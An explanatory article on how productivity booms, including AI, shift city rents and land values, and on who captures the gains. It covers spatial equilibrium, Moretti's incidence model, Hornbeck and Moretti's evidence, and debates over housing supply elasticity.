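# How AI could change city rents, where people live and who captures the gains

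## What is land rent, and why does it differ between cities?

When work in a city becomes more productive, wages there tend to rise and more people want to live there. If builders cannot add homes quickly, home prices rise too. Part of the gain then goes to whoever owns the land under the homes, whether or not they helped produce it.

Artificial intelligence (AI) makes some cities richer, especially those where the companies that build it have their offices. It may also eliminate the kind of office job that made those cities expensive. Most of the ideas needed to understand these effects are older than AI, and they start with the difference between a house and the land it stands on.

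### A house and its site

If a house sells for $1.5 million and would cost $500,000 to rebuild, the remaining $1 million is the land value, the price of the site without the building. A builder could put up a similar house a few miles away at a similar cost, but nobody can create more land in the original location. Economists call land in a given place a fixed factor, meaning an input whose quantity cannot grow.

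Housing rent, which is what a tenant pays for the whole home, can be split in the same way as the price. Part of it covers the building, and the rest is land rent, which is what the site earns in a year for its location alone. Suppose the house rents for $80,000 a year and there are no taxes. The owner has $500,000 tied up in the building and wants a 6 percent return on it, or $30,000, plus 2 percent, or $10,000, to cover wear. That leaves $40,000 of land rent. The site earns half of the rent but makes up two thirds of the price, because the building wears out and the site does not, and because buyers expect the site's rent to grow.

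Researchers also measure land values by subtracting the cost of the building from the value of the property. *The Price of Residential Land for Counties, ZIP Codes, and Census Tracts* (Davis, Larson and colleagues, 2019) does this for 6.7 million appraisals of American houses, using what it would cost to replace each building in its present, worn state. Suppose a house is appraised at $1.5 million, and a new copy of the building would cost $500,000. If the existing building is half worn out, it counts for $250,000 and the land for $1.25 million.

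Subtracting a structure's depreciated replacement cost from the property's price undervalues the land when a house is near the end of its life. In a simple model from Davis and colleagues, a new house is worth 100, of which 30 is land. After 80 years the owner is about to knock it down, and the property sells for 30, the value of the bare site. The old structure still has a depreciated replacement cost of 10.8, so subtraction gives only 19.2 for the land. Davis and colleagues therefore keep only houses that appraisers give an effective age of 15 years or less.

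Land makes up a large share of American house values, but the share varies widely between counties. *Land Price Appreciation During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), from the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates the mortgage buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, estimates that land made up 39.9 percent of the value of single-family homes in 2022, up from 37.0 percent in 2012. The share is about 18 percent in the median county and below about 51 percent in all but the top 1 percent of counties, so the house in the example stands on unusually expensive land. The price of an acre varies far more. Davis and colleagues found that land in the largest metro areas (cities plus the suburbs whose residents commute to them) costs about 25 times as much as land in the smallest. An acre of residential land in the most expensive ZIP codes of the San Francisco area averaged about $20 million,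 according to FHFA (2020).

Construction costs also vary between cities, mainly because labor costs do, but not by enough to explain gaps this large. *The Economics Approach to Cities* (Glaeser, 2007) cites an estimate that construction costs explain about a fifth of the variation in house prices across the United States. Most of the rest reflects what people will pay for the location and how hard it is to get permission to build there.

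### From yearly rent to price

A buyer of land pays today for rents that will arrive over many years. A dollar of rent next year is worth less than a dollar now, because the buyer could have put the money to work elsewhere. The discount rate is the yearly return that the buyer gives up. If a site will earn rent *R* over the coming year, rents grow at a rate *g* and the discount rate is *r*, the value of all future rents is

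*R*/(1 + *r*) + *R*(1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*)² + *R*(1 + *g*)²/(1 + *r*)³ + …

Each term is the one before it multiplied by (1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*). As long as *r* is larger than *g* the terms shrink, and the sum comes to

price = rent / (discount rate − growth rate).

Economists call this the Gordon growth model. A site that earns $20,000 a year, with a discount rate of 6 percent and rents growing at 2 percent, is worth $20,000 / 0.04, or $500,000. If buyers come to expect growth of 3 percent, it is worth $20,000 / 0.03, or about $667,000. The price rises by a third while the tenant pays the same rent. Even after ten years of faster growth, the yearly rent would be only about $26,900 instead of $24,400. This is capitalization, in which an expected future gain raises an asset's price today. It is why land prices can jump well before rents do, and why they can jump for a gain that never arrives.

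A rise in land prices is therefore hard to interpret. A fall in the discount rate from 6 to 5 percent, with growth still at 2 percent, also raises the site's price from $500,000 to $667,000, even if expectations for the city haven't changed. A change in expected growth also has a larger effect when the discount rate is lower. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the same rise in expected growth from 2 to 3 percent doubles the price, from $1 million to $2 million. *Assessing High House Prices* makes the general point that house prices react more strongly to changes in fundamentals when long-term interest rates are low.

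The formula's main weakness is that it assumes growth continues at one rate forever. If buyers expect 3 percent growth for ten years and 2 percent after that, the site is worth about $542,000, a rise of 8 percent instead of 33 percent. The price therefore depends heavily on how long buyers think a boom will last. *A Trend and Variance Decomposition of the Rent-Price Ratio in Housing Markets* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2006) uses a more flexible version in which rent growth, interest rates and the extra return that housing investors demand can all change over time.

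Hilber and Mense (2025) argue in *The Rise and Fall of the Price-to-Rent Ratio* that the formula also leaves out how easily a city can build. In their model, growth in local demand tends to persist, so buyers expect more good years after a good one. Where builders can respond, buyers know that new homes will hold down future rents. Where builders cannot respond, expected rents rise by more than current rents, and the ratio of prices to rents rises for several years before falling back. A high ratio in such a city need not be a bubble, but it depends on the demand continuing.

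### Two cities

The standard explanation for why land earns more in one city than in another comes from papers by Sherwin Rosen (1979) and Jennifer Roback (1982). Their model assumes spatial equilibrium, in which wages, housing costs and local attractions balance so that the marginal worker would gain nothing by moving.

Start with the workers. Employers in City A pay $120,000 a year and employers in City B pay $90,000 for the same job. The cities are equally pleasant, and a standard home in City B rents for $24,000, which leaves a worker there with $66,000. If the same home rented for $44,000 in City A, a worker there would have $76,000 left, and people would move from B to A for the extra $10,000. As they arrive they bid up rents in A, and they stop coming when the rent reaches $54,000, because at that point both cities leave them with $66,000. (Arrivals could also push down wages in A.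 The example holds wages still to keep the arithmetic short.)

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | $120,000 | $90,000 |
| Housing rent | $54,000 | $24,000 |
| of which building | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| of which land | $34,000 | $4,000 |
| Left after housing | $66,000 | $66,000 |

If the building costs $20,000 a year in both cities, land rent is higher in City A by the full $30,000 difference in wages. Housing in City A is a little over twice as expensive as in City B, and land is more than eight times as expensive.

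Pleasant surroundings raise rents in the same way as high wages. If City A also has a coastline that workers value at $5,000 a year, its rent can rise to $59,000 before anyone prefers to leave. Where pay is high and homes are cheap, something else about the place must be putting people off. *The Wealth of Cities* (Glaeser and Gottlieb, 2009) gives Rochester, Minnesota, as an example of an American city where wages are very high after adjusting for local prices.

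The workers' side takes the wage gap as given, but the gap needs explaining, because a firm in City A could cut its wage bill by a quarter, or $30,000 per worker, by moving to City B. If it also pays $6,000 a year more per worker for office space in A, and firms in both cities sell the same product at the same national price, it can only stay in business if each of its workers produces $36,000 more a year than a worker in B. Firms would leave A if the advantage were smaller, and more would open there if it were larger, competing for staff and offices until higher wages and rents had used up the extra profit.

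Land is expensive in a place either because people are more productive there or because they like being there. Redding (2024), in *Spatial Economics*, treats this as the key implication of the model. Alaska shows why both factors matter. Glaeser explains that high pay there compensates workers for the cold, and employers can afford it because of the state's natural resources.

The model assumes that workers are identical and can move freely, and neither is true. Family, friends and habits tie people to a city, so the balance holds only for the marginal worker, who would be equally well off staying or leaving. A person with strong ties to City A may be much better off there than anywhere else, even after paying the rent. Glaeser and Gottlieb accept that moving takes time and money, but they point out that rents can adjust much faster than people can move, which may be enough to keep the balance.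 They also say that nobody has been able to test very precisely whether the balance holds, because the yearly cost of owning a home is so hard to measure.

### Why some places are more productive

Economists attribute most of the productivity of expensive cities to agglomeration, the rise in productivity that comes from many firms and workers being close together. A port or a coal mine can also make a place productive, but few expensive cities now depend on either. Glaeser (2010) traces all the benefits of agglomeration to lower costs of moving goods, people and ideas. A firm in a crowded city finds specialized staff and suppliers more easily, and its employees learn from others in their trade. Glaeser gives the example of a lawyer, who is usually more productive in Manhattan than in rural Montana because potential clients in finance are close by.

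Agglomeration reinforces itself, since each firm that arrives makes the city a little more useful to the others. Expensive land is one of the main limits on this process. Land prices rise as activity concentrates in one place, and *Quantitative Urban Economics* (Redding, 2024) lists the ways people respond. They live in smaller homes, build taller or commute from farther out, and all of these have drawbacks.

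### How AI can reach a city's land

Redding lists AI, remote working and self-driving vehicles among the technologies whose effect on cities is still an open question. AI can change what people will pay for a city's land in three ways, and all three can happen in the same city at once.

AI engineers, founders and investors with high salaries or valuable shares compete with other residents for homes, and their companies compete for offices. This can raise a city's rents even if no other work there has become more productive. Teachers and cooks whose pay has not changed also face the higher rents, so either employers raise their pay or some of them leave.

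Workers who use AI produce more, and the effect on rents depends heavily on where those workers are. If AI raises wages by 10 percent in both cities, and City B can build enough homes to keep its rent at $24,000, workers in B have $75,000 left after housing. The rent in City A then settles at $57,000, only $3,000 higher than before. If AI raises wages by 10 percent in City A alone, the rent there rises to $66,000, and landowners collect the entire $12,000 raise. That extreme result assumes that workers are identical and move freely. In practice, how workers and landowners divide the gain depends on how attached people are to places and how readily builders add homes. *Local Labor Markets* (Moretti, 2010) offers a framework for studying this division.

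A worker displaced by AI, meaning one who loses a job because the work is automated or moved, can no longer bid as much for a home in City A and may leave the city. The cost of the building does not fall with demand, so land rent absorbs the whole loss. If housing rent in City A drops from $54,000 to $44,000, a fall of 19 percent, land rent drops from $34,000 to $24,000, a fall of 29 percent. Agglomeration can make this worse, because the remaining firms lose some of the clients and colleagues who made the city worth its rent. Land prices can fall before any workers leave, because they depend on expected rents. At a 6 percent discount rate, a site earning $34,000 a year is worth $850,000 if buyers expect rents to grow by 2 percent a year, but a fifth less, $680,000, if they expect 1 percent.

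## Who gains when a city becomes more productive?

The City A example assumes that workers are identical and free to move. Moretti uses a model of two cities, where some workers are more attached to a place than others, to work out how workers and landowners divide a raise. Economists call this the incidence of the gain, meaning who ends up better or worse off after wages and rents adjust.

### Moretti's two cities

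The model has a fixed number of workers and two cities, a and b, which start out identical, unlike the earlier example, where City A was richer than City B from the start. Each worker rents one home, and the landowners live elsewhere. A worker's well-being in a city is the wage minus the rent, plus the value of the local attractions and the worker's personal attachment to the city, all measured in dollars a year.

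Moretti assumes that workers' attachment to city a minus their attachment to city b is spread evenly from −s to s. If s is $5,000, the people most attached to a would stay until life in b paid $5,000 a year more, while people near the middle would move for a few dollars. Workers are therefore less mobile when s is larger.

Rent in each city rises in a straight line with its population. The slopes, k_a and k_b, are steep where building is difficult. To simplify the arithmetic, we multiply each slope by the size of the national workforce to get K_a and K_b. If K_b is $40,000, rent in b rises by $400 a year for every 1 percent of the national workforce that moves there. If K_b is $5,000, it rises by $50.

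Suppose firms in city b become more productive and wages there rise by D. In this model newcomers do not push wages down, because investors supply as much capital as firms want at a fixed world price, so offices and machines arrive along with the workers. Wages in city a do not change, for the same reason.

If a share m of the national workforce moves from a to b, rent in b rises by K_b × m and rent in a falls by K_a × m. The advantage of living in b shrinks from D to D − (K_a + K_b) × m. Meanwhile each new mover is a little more attached to a than the last one. Since attachment varies evenly over a range of 2s, it takes an advantage of 2s × m to persuade a share m of all workers to move. People stop moving when the two amounts are equal:

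D − (K_a + K_b) × m = 2s × m, so m = D / (K_a + K_b + 2s).

Multiplying m by each city's slope gives the changes in rent:

rent increase in b = D × K_b / (K_a + K_b + 2s)

rent decrease in a = D × K_a / (K_a + K_b + 2s)

For a raise of $10,000, with s at $5,000 and K_a at $10,000, the table compares a city b where builders add homes slowly with one where they add them quickly.

| | b builds slowly (K_b = $40,000) | b builds readily (K_b = $5,000) |
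|---|---|---|
| Share of national workforce that moves to b | 17% | 40% |
| Rent in b | +$6,667 | +$2,000 |
| Workers in b, after rent | +$3,333 | +$8,000 |
| Rent in a | −$1,667 | −$4,000 |
| Workers in a, after rent | +$1,667 | +$4,000 |

Workers who stay in city a gain even though their pay has not changed, because housing there became cheaper when others left. For each remaining tenant, landowners there lose exactly as much as the tenant gains.

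To convert these changes per worker and per home into totals, suppose the country has 100,000 workers. When b builds slowly, landowners in b gain $389 million a year, landowners in a lose $69 million, and workers gain $264 million. These figures subtract the cost of supplying the extra homes and what movers lose by leaving a place they liked. Landowners as a group get about 55 percent of the total gain. When b builds readily, landowners in b gain $140 million, landowners in a lose $120 million, and workers gain $680 million, so landowners get about 3 percent. The total gain is also larger, at $700 million instead of $583 million, because more people reach the better-paid jobs.

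The formula also covers some extreme cases. If nobody would move, rents stay the same and workers in b keep the full raise. If nobody can add homes in b, nobody new can live there, and rents rise by the full raise. If builders can add any number of homes in b at the same cost, rents there never rise. If workers have no attachment to either city, they must end up equally well off in both, so workers in b gain only as much as workers in a gain from cheaper rent. In the earlier example, workers moved freely and rent in City B never changed, so City A's landowners collected the whole raise.

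More of a city's productivity gain generally goes to whichever side is harder to move or expand. Workers with strong ties to a city keep more of a local pay raise than workers who would readily live elsewhere, because fewer newcomers compete with them for homes. Landowners keep more where the housing supply elasticity (the percentage by which the housing stock grows when prices rise by 1 percent) is low.

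A raise rarely goes to everyone. Moretti also works out a version of the model in which skilled and unskilled workers have different employers but rent in the same housing market. Suppose half the workers in each city are engineers, b is slow to build housing, and only the engineers in b get a raise, of $5,000. Rent in b rises by $1,667, so the engineers there keep $3,333 of their raise and everyone else in b loses $1,667. Many of those who lose move to a, where rent has fallen by $417.

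Moretti intends the model for the long run and thinks it poorly suited to year-to-year changes. The model also assumes that a city's housing stock can shrink as easily as it grows. But houses last for decades, so rents in a city that loses people can fall further than the formula predicts.

### Factories in the 1980s

Hornbeck and Moretti (2019), in *Estimating Who Benefits from Productivity Growth*, studied how 193 American metro areas changed when their factories became more productive. They measured total factor productivity, the value of a factory's output after accounting for the labor, capital and materials used to make it. Productivity rose by 5.3 percent in the average city between 1980 and 1990. It fell by 2.2 percent at the 10th percentile of cities and rose by 13.7 percent at the 90th.

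Simply comparing these cities would be misleading. A better university, for example, might make local firms more productive and also attract people who like living near it, and both would raise rents. Productivity is also hard to measure, and the errors tend to make its effects look smaller than they are.

Hornbeck and Moretti therefore use instruments, variables that predict a city's productivity growth but should have no other connection to its pay or rents. Their main instrument combines a city's 1980 mix of industries with the productivity growth of those industries in the rest of the country. If an industry became more productive everywhere else, a city with a lot of it probably did too, for reasons that had little to do with the city. Three more instruments replace national productivity growth with, respectively, patents in the technologies a city specialized in, other rich countries'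 export growth in its industries, and its industries' stock returns. Investors in 1980 could hardly have predicted the next decade's stock returns, so home buyers are unlikely to have priced them in.

The table shows the estimated effect, using the main instrument, of a 1 percent rise in a city's manufacturing productivity during the 1980s.

| Percent change since 1980 | By 1990 | By 2000 | By 2010 |
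|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.38 | 4.16 | 4.03 |
| Annual earnings | 0.91 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| Rent | 0.98 | 1.47 | 1.09 |
| Home values | 1.74 | 2.46 | 3.05 |
| Purchasing power: renters | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Purchasing power: owners who stay | 0.68 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Purchasing power: owners who can spend the gain on their home | 1.01 | 1.60 | 1.57 |

Earnings eventually rose by more than productivity did. Hornbeck and Moretti think this could reflect agglomeration, in which new residents and businesses make a city even more productive. Home values rose by more than rents, which suggests that buyers expected rents to keep rising and paid more for homes as a result.

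Purchasing power means earnings minus the rise in the local cost of living. Housing takes about a third of spending, but haircuts and restaurant meals also become more expensive in a city where rents rise. Hornbeck and Moretti estimate that each 1 percent increase in rent reduces a renter's purchasing power by 0.56 percent in total. Higher living costs took away 57 percent of the raise by 2000 and 42 percent by 2010. Hornbeck and Moretti describe the loss as roughly two thirds, and NBER's *Who Gains When a City Has a Productivity Spurt?* (2018), a summary of their work, repeats that figure, but the loss in their own table is smaller.

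Owners who bought before the boom did better. Those who stay in the same house pay more for local services but not higher rent, and those who sell and move to a cheaper city can also spend the profit from the sale. In both cases, much of the benefit comes from owning a home in the booming city rather than working there.

*Homeownership and the Distributional Effects of Local Shocks* (Greaney, 2026) finds an even larger role for ownership. It simulates households that age, save, buy or rent, and face moving costs between American cities. A 1 percent rise in a city's productivity increases its residents' lifetime welfare by 0.37 percent on average, but by only 0.03 percent in the same model without homeownership. Elderly renters are worse off because their rent rises and they earn no wages. The 0.03 percent is far below what Hornbeck and Moretti find for renters, but the two are not directly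 comparable because Greaney's figure covers a whole lifetime, including years in retirement and in other cities, while Hornbeck and Moretti measure full-time workers' purchasing power in a given year.

The four instruments behind the factory estimates predict fast growth in quite different cities. Predicted growth is fastest in Richmond, Virginia, with the main instrument, in Stamford, Connecticut, with the patent one, and in Greenville, South Carolina, with the stock market one. All four imply that renters had gained between 0.46 and 1.08 percent by 2000. But the patent and export instruments predict actual productivity growth only weakly, and with the patent and stock market instruments the renters' gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A formal test finds no conflict between the instruments, though the estimates are so imprecise that it could detect only large differences.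 The evidence that homeowners did better than renters is stronger, because that follows from rising rents, which all four instruments show.

By 2000, a 1 percent productivity gain had raised rents by 2.3 percent in cities where housing supply responds less than average to prices, and by 1.2 percent in other cities. The difference is in the direction the model predicts, but it could be due to chance.

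### Education and mobility

By 2000, a 1 percent productivity gain had increased the number of college graduates working in a city by 5.82 percent and the number of workers with a high school education or less by 3.23 percent. Graduates' earnings rose by 0.87 percent and the less educated group's by 1.23 percent. The difference in earnings was clearer in 1990, when the figures were 0.60 and 1.12 percent. In Moretti's model, s is larger for less educated workers, who move less, so fewer newcomers compete with them for jobs when local demand rises.

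Productivity growth in factories therefore narrowed the gap between high and low earners in the cities where it happened. But rents and other local prices reduced the advantage of less educated workers. Among renters, the long-run gain in purchasing power was 0.40 percent for workers with a high school education or less and 0.31 percent for college graduates, which are too close to tell apart.

### Gains that reach other cities

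People who move to a booming city leave jobs and homes behind. Hornbeck and Moretti estimate what this does to the places they leave, using more assumptions than in the rest of the study. They start with the number of workers each city gained because of its productivity growth. They assume that these workers came from other cities in the same proportions as migrants did between 1975 and 1980. Then they use existing estimates of housing supply to work out how far rents fell in the cities that lost people, and an assumption about employers' demand for labor to work out how far pay rose there. (In Moretti's two-city model pay in a does not rise, because capital leaves along with the workers.)

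Hornbeck and Moretti estimate that Houston's 2.4 percent productivity gain in the 1980s brought in 86,031 workers by 2000, including 4,551 from Dallas. In other cities, it raised annual earnings by an average of only $9 and lowered yearly rent by an average of $8, in 2017 dollars. But many cities had productivity gains of their own, and these small effects add up. Overall, Hornbeck and Moretti estimate that 38 percent of the total increase in workers' purchasing power occurred outside the city where productivity had grown. The share was 56 percent for college graduates and 35 percent for less educated workers, because graduates are more likely to move, so those who stay become scarcer.

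Counting growth in both their own city and other cities, renters and owners did about equally well, with purchasing power up by 11 to 12 percent over 20 years. Nearly two thirds of renters' gain came from growth in other cities. Owners gained more than renters from a boom in their own city, but booms elsewhere reduced the value of their property.

By 2000, productivity growth in the average renter's own city had raised their yearly housing costs by $1,286, while growth in other cities had lowered them by $1,059. The net increase of $227 is about 5 percent of the $4,754 rise in the average renter's earnings. Hornbeck, quoted in Chicago Booth's *Who Benefits Most from Productivity Growth?*, concludes that American homeowners as a whole are "not capturing a substantial portion of the gains from productivity growth."

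That conclusion depends on where the growth happens. In the worked example, landowners as a group got about 3 percent of the gain when the booming city built housing readily and about 55 percent when it built slowly. Factory growth in the 1980s drew people to many cities where building was fairly easy. A boom concentrated in a few cities with scarce housing could leave landowners with much more of the gain.

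### Two versions of the same study

Hornbeck and Moretti (2018), an earlier version of the study titled *Who Benefits From Productivity Growth?*, wrote in their abstract that a higher cost of living "largely offset" the increase in renters' earnings. The abstract of the published version, *Estimating Who Benefits from Productivity Growth* (2024), states that local workers benefit "even after subtracting increases in housing costs" and no longer separates renters from owners.

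Both statements can be true of the same numbers, since a renter who loses 57 percent of a raise has lost most of it but is still better off. The gains in the two abstracts may also be net of different costs, since the older abstract mentions the whole cost of living and the newer one only housing. Using the 2019 estimates, a renter keeps about two thirds of the raise after housing costs, and about 43 percent after other local prices too. In both versions, less educated workers gain more locally and college graduates gain more from growth in other cities.

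### From factories to AI

The factory results may be a poor guide to AI. Manufacturing employed about 20 million Americans in the period Hornbeck and Moretti study, and they estimate that each factory job created by productivity growth led to 1.6 other local jobs within a decade. The companies that build AI employ far fewer people, and many of them are in the San Francisco Bay Area, where adding homes is unusually hard. Many residents there who have no connection to AI could face higher rents without getting a raise. Moretti's example of engineers and everyone else may describe the Bay Area better than the factory data.

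Migration within the United States has also been in long-term decline, as Greaney notes, and this would keep more of a city's gain in that city. If s rises from $5,000 to $20,000 in the example where b builds slowly, rent in b rises by $4,444 instead of $6,667, and workers in a gain $1,111 instead of $1,667. But if people move less because housing in booming cities is scarce, the better comparison is a higher K_b, which helps landowners in b and hurts workers in both cities.

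Productivity growth in factories also increased the demand for workers, at least in the cities that had it, whereas AI may not. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models workers whom AI can replace. They have to compete with AI on price, and that price falls as the technology improves, so they lose even while the economy as a whole gains. In a city full of such workers, D is negative and rents fall.

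*The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2025) compares American commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labor market, from 2010 to 2021. Huang uses each zone's mix of industries to predict how many of its firms would use AI. Where predicted use was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places), average wages ended up 2.34 percent lower relative to other places, and the employed share of the population was about 1 percentage point lower. The data predate ChatGPT, and Huang's definition of AI includes automated vehicles that move goods around warehouses, so the results may not apply well to current systems. The results also describe places that use AI, and Huang notes that the places that build it may be different ones.

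Comparing places also cannot show whether the country as a whole gained, because changes in one city can affect others. Hornbeck and Moretti had to estimate effects on other cities separately for the same reason. In Huang's national model, which is fitted to the local results, AI can raise or lower average wages, depending mainly on how much money it saves the firms that adopt it.

In Moretti's model, workers and landowners receive the whole gain because competition eliminates firms' profits and capital earns the same return everywhere. If AI companies and chip makers keep large profits, part of the gain goes to their shareholders instead. That part raises a city's rents only to the extent that those shareholders, or the people they pay, want to live there.

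## How much does housing supply matter?

In Moretti's two-city model, landowners capture far more of the gains from a boom when the booming city builds slowly. Economists disagree about how much American cities differ in how quickly they build, and about how much the country loses when its most productive cities build too little.

### A formula for house prices

Suppose a boom makes people want 20 percent more housing in a city than they wanted before at the same prices. Economists call this a demand shift. As prices rise, some people settle for less space or leave, and builders add homes. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which the amount of housing people want falls when prices rise by 1 percent. If it is 0.7 and prices rise by *P* percent, people end up wanting 20 − 0.7*P* percent more housing than before the boom. If the supply elasticity is *S*, builders add *S* × *P* percent.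 Prices settle where the two amounts are equal:

20 − 0.7*P* = *S* × *P*, so *P* = 20 / (*S* + 0.7).

In general,

price growth = demand shift / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

| | Supply elasticity 0.5 | Supply elasticity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | +16.7% | +5.4% |
| Housing stock | +8.3% | +16.2% |

*Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth Across U.S. Cities* (Louie, Mondragon and Wieland, 2025) adds a supply shock to the same formula, meaning any change in the housing stock that prices did not cause. The paper applies this formula to changes over 20 years or more. Over a year or two, nearly every city has a low supply elasticity because homes take a long time to plan and build.

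The formula also needs a different supply elasticity when demand falls. Glaeser and Gyourko (2018), in *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply*, use Detroit as an example of a city where demand has dropped sharply. Houses are durable, so the stock there barely shrinks and prices fall instead. If the supply elasticity is zero when demand falls, a 20 percent drop in demand lowers prices by 20 / 0.7, or about 29 percent. Prices in a city that builds readily could therefore rise by 5 percent in an AI boom and fall by 29 percent if AI later removed the same amount of demand.

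### Measuring how easily a city can build

Prices and the number of homes both depend on supply and demand, so researchers can't read the supply elasticity directly from the data. They instead use instruments for demand, such as a city's industry mix or climate. If the increase in demand that these instruments predict raises prices by 10 percent and the housing stock by 15 percent, the supply elasticity is 1.5.

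The best-known estimates come from *The Geographic Determinants of Housing Supply* (2010), in which Saiz used satellite data to measure how much land in each American metro area is under water or too steep to build on (a slope above 15 percent). In San Diego, about 60 percent of the area within 50 kilometers of the center is unsuitable for development. Saiz found that most metro areas known for inelastic housing supply have very little developable land.

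Regulation matters too, and Saiz estimates each metro area's housing supply elasticity from both its geography and its land use rules. The Wharton Residential Land Use Regulation Index is the usual measure of how restrictive those rules are. The effects of geography and regulation are hard to separate because the constraints respond to prices and population growth. A growing city with little land left may become expensive and then adopt stricter rules.

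Saiz's estimates of housing supply elasticity average 3.56 in the half of metro areas ranked as easier to build in and 1.51 in the other half. With a demand elasticity of 0.7, a 20 percent increase in demand would raise prices by about 5 percent in the easier half and 9 percent in the harder half, a smaller gap than in the table above.

In *The Microgeography of Housing Supply*, Baum-Snow and Han (2024) estimate that a 1 percent rise in prices increases the number of homes in the average urban neighborhood by only 0.3 percent, and floor space by 0.5 percent. These elasticities are much lower than Saiz's metro-wide estimates, partly because a metro area can also grow at its edges. Supply responds more strongly farther from the center, mostly because there is more undeveloped land, the land is flatter and the rules are looser. New construction makes up about half of the response in the number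 of homes, and teardowns and renovations are also important. Baum-Snow and Han find that elasticities vary more within metro areas than between them.

### What housing limits cost the country

If similar workers produce more in New York or the San Francisco Bay Area than elsewhere, the country loses output when scarce housing keeps people out of these places. *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (Hsieh and Moretti, 2019) tries to measure this loss with a spatial equilibrium model of 220 metro areas from 1964 to 2009. In the model, employers pay each worker what the last worker hired adds to output. A wage gap between two cities is therefore a gap in what one more worker would add, so national output rises when someone moves to the city with higher wages.

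Hsieh and Moretti calculated that if New York, San Francisco and San Jose had had the land use rules of the median American city, yearly growth in national output would have been 36.3 percent higher. GDP in 2009 would have been 3.7 percent higher, worth an extra $3,685 a year to the average worker.

These two percentages cannot both be right. The economist Bryan Caplan did the arithmetic in 2021 in Bet On It's *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation*. Output in the model grew by 0.795 percent a year, so 36.3 percent faster growth would be 1.084 percent a year. After 45 years, that would make GDP 14 percent higher. Hsieh and Moretti confirmed the mistake, which suggested at the time that their result was too small.

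Brian Greaney, whose work on homeownership appeared earlier, found a more serious problem when trying to reproduce the result. Greaney (2026), a comment also titled *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, reports errors in the computer code. In the corrected model, looser rules in the three areas would lower national output. Greaney attributes this strange result to how the model treats population.

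Hsieh and Moretti set the price of housing in a city equal to a constant multiplied by the city's population raised to a power. The power is larger where building is difficult, so looser rules reduce it. Takahashi (2025), in lecture slides on *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, shows that the results depend on the units the model uses to count people. Suppose a city has 4 million of a country's 100 million workers, and looser rules reduce the power from 0.6 to 0.3. If the model counts individual workers, the price at the current population falls by 99 percent. If it counts shares of the national workforce, the city's population is 0.04, and the price rises to 2.6 times its old level, because raising a fraction to a smaller power gives a larger number. Hsieh and Moretti set the national total to one, so every city's population was a fraction. This probably explains why the corrected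 code showed that deregulation would reduce output.

To solve this, Greaney divides each city's population by its 1970 level, which gives a ratio with no units. In a city that has grown by 50 percent since then, the same change in the rules lowers the price by 11 percent. With population measured this way, looser rules in the three areas do raise national output, but by roughly a hundredth of the original estimate. Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (2023), by the economist Salim Furth, cites a gain of 0.02 percent of GDP from an earlier version of Greaney's notes.

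Hsieh disputed the criticism in 2023, arguing that Greaney had left out economy-wide adjustments that make the choice of units irrelevant. Furth notes that Hsieh's reply does not address the coding errors. The journal that published the original article published Greaney's comment in 2026.

The corrected figure is not a good estimate of the cost of housing limits either. In the main version of the model, workers who move lower wages in the city they join and raise them in the city they leave, so large moves produce little net gain. That version also leaves out agglomeration. Furth prefers Gilles Duranton and Diego Puga's model, which treats agglomeration in more detail, but he doubts that newcomers would be as productive as the people already in Silicon Valley or Manhattan. He cites research that attributes between half and two thirds of the wage differences between places to who lives there.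 The national cost of restrictive rules therefore remains uncertain, and the 36 percent figure should not be used.

### Do the measured differences matter?

If the measured elasticities are accurate, the same growth in demand should raise prices more and add fewer homes where building is difficult. Louie and colleagues tested this on about 320 American metro areas between 2000 and 2020. They split the metro areas into an easier half and a harder half for building, using each of four measures: Saiz's elasticities, Baum-Snow and Han's elasticities, the Wharton index, and Davis and colleagues' estimates of land's share of home values.

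Their measure of demand is total income growth, which combines growth in population and in income per person. They estimated the equation

price growth = *a* + *b* × income growth + *c* × *E* + *d* × (income growth × *E*),

where *E* is 1 in the easier half and 0 in the harder half. The number *b* gives the extra price growth that goes with each extra point of income growth in the harder half, and *d* is how much this differs in the easier half. They also estimated the same equation for growth in the number of homes. If easier building holds down prices in a boom, *d* should be negative for prices and positive for homes.

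Louie and colleagues found that *d* was close to zero for prices with all four measures. In both halves, an extra percentage point of income growth went with an extra 0.5 to 0.6 points of price growth. The number of homes, population and rents followed the same pattern. Only the Wharton index showed slightly more building in the easier half, and this difference disappeared when they excluded cities with little growth. Results for 1980 to 2020 were similar. Comparing prices with the number of homes gives a supply elasticity of about 1 in both halves.

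House prices rose faster in places where it is hard to build. Where Saiz's estimates of housing supply elasticity are lowest, real prices rose by about 50 percent over the 20 years, compared with about 10 percent where they are highest. But the number of homes grew no faster in the high-elasticity places, which suggests that more building did not keep prices down there. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions*, compare San Francisco and Houston. Real house prices grew slightly faster than real income per person in both cities, at 2.4 versus 2.2 percent a year in San Francisco and 1 versus 0.83 percent in Houston.

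### Objections and replies

Scott Sumner, writing at Econlib in May 2025, objected that population growth is partly a result of housing supply. He argues that few people have moved to California in recent years because building limits made housing there so expensive. He compares the study by Louie and colleagues to a claim that Europeans use less gasoline because they have smaller cars and use public transport, when high gas taxes are part of the reason they do both. Sumner also quotes Michael Wiebe's more formal version of the criticism, that the study treats total income as demand even though supply limits help determine it.

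Furth made this objection too. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) answer it in *Response to Furth (2025)* with a standard model of a local economy. They agree that total income depends on housing supply, but they show that this does not hide differences in supply. The table applies their model to two cities where wages rise by 5.5 percent, housing takes 30 percent of spending, and the workforce grows by 5 percent for every 1 percent rise in purchasing power.

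| | Supply elasticity 3 | Supply elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | +18.5% | +11% |
| Total income | +24% | +16.5% |
| Housing stock | +18% | +5.5% |
| House prices | +6% | +11% |
| Price growth per 1% of total income growth | 0.25% | 0.67% |

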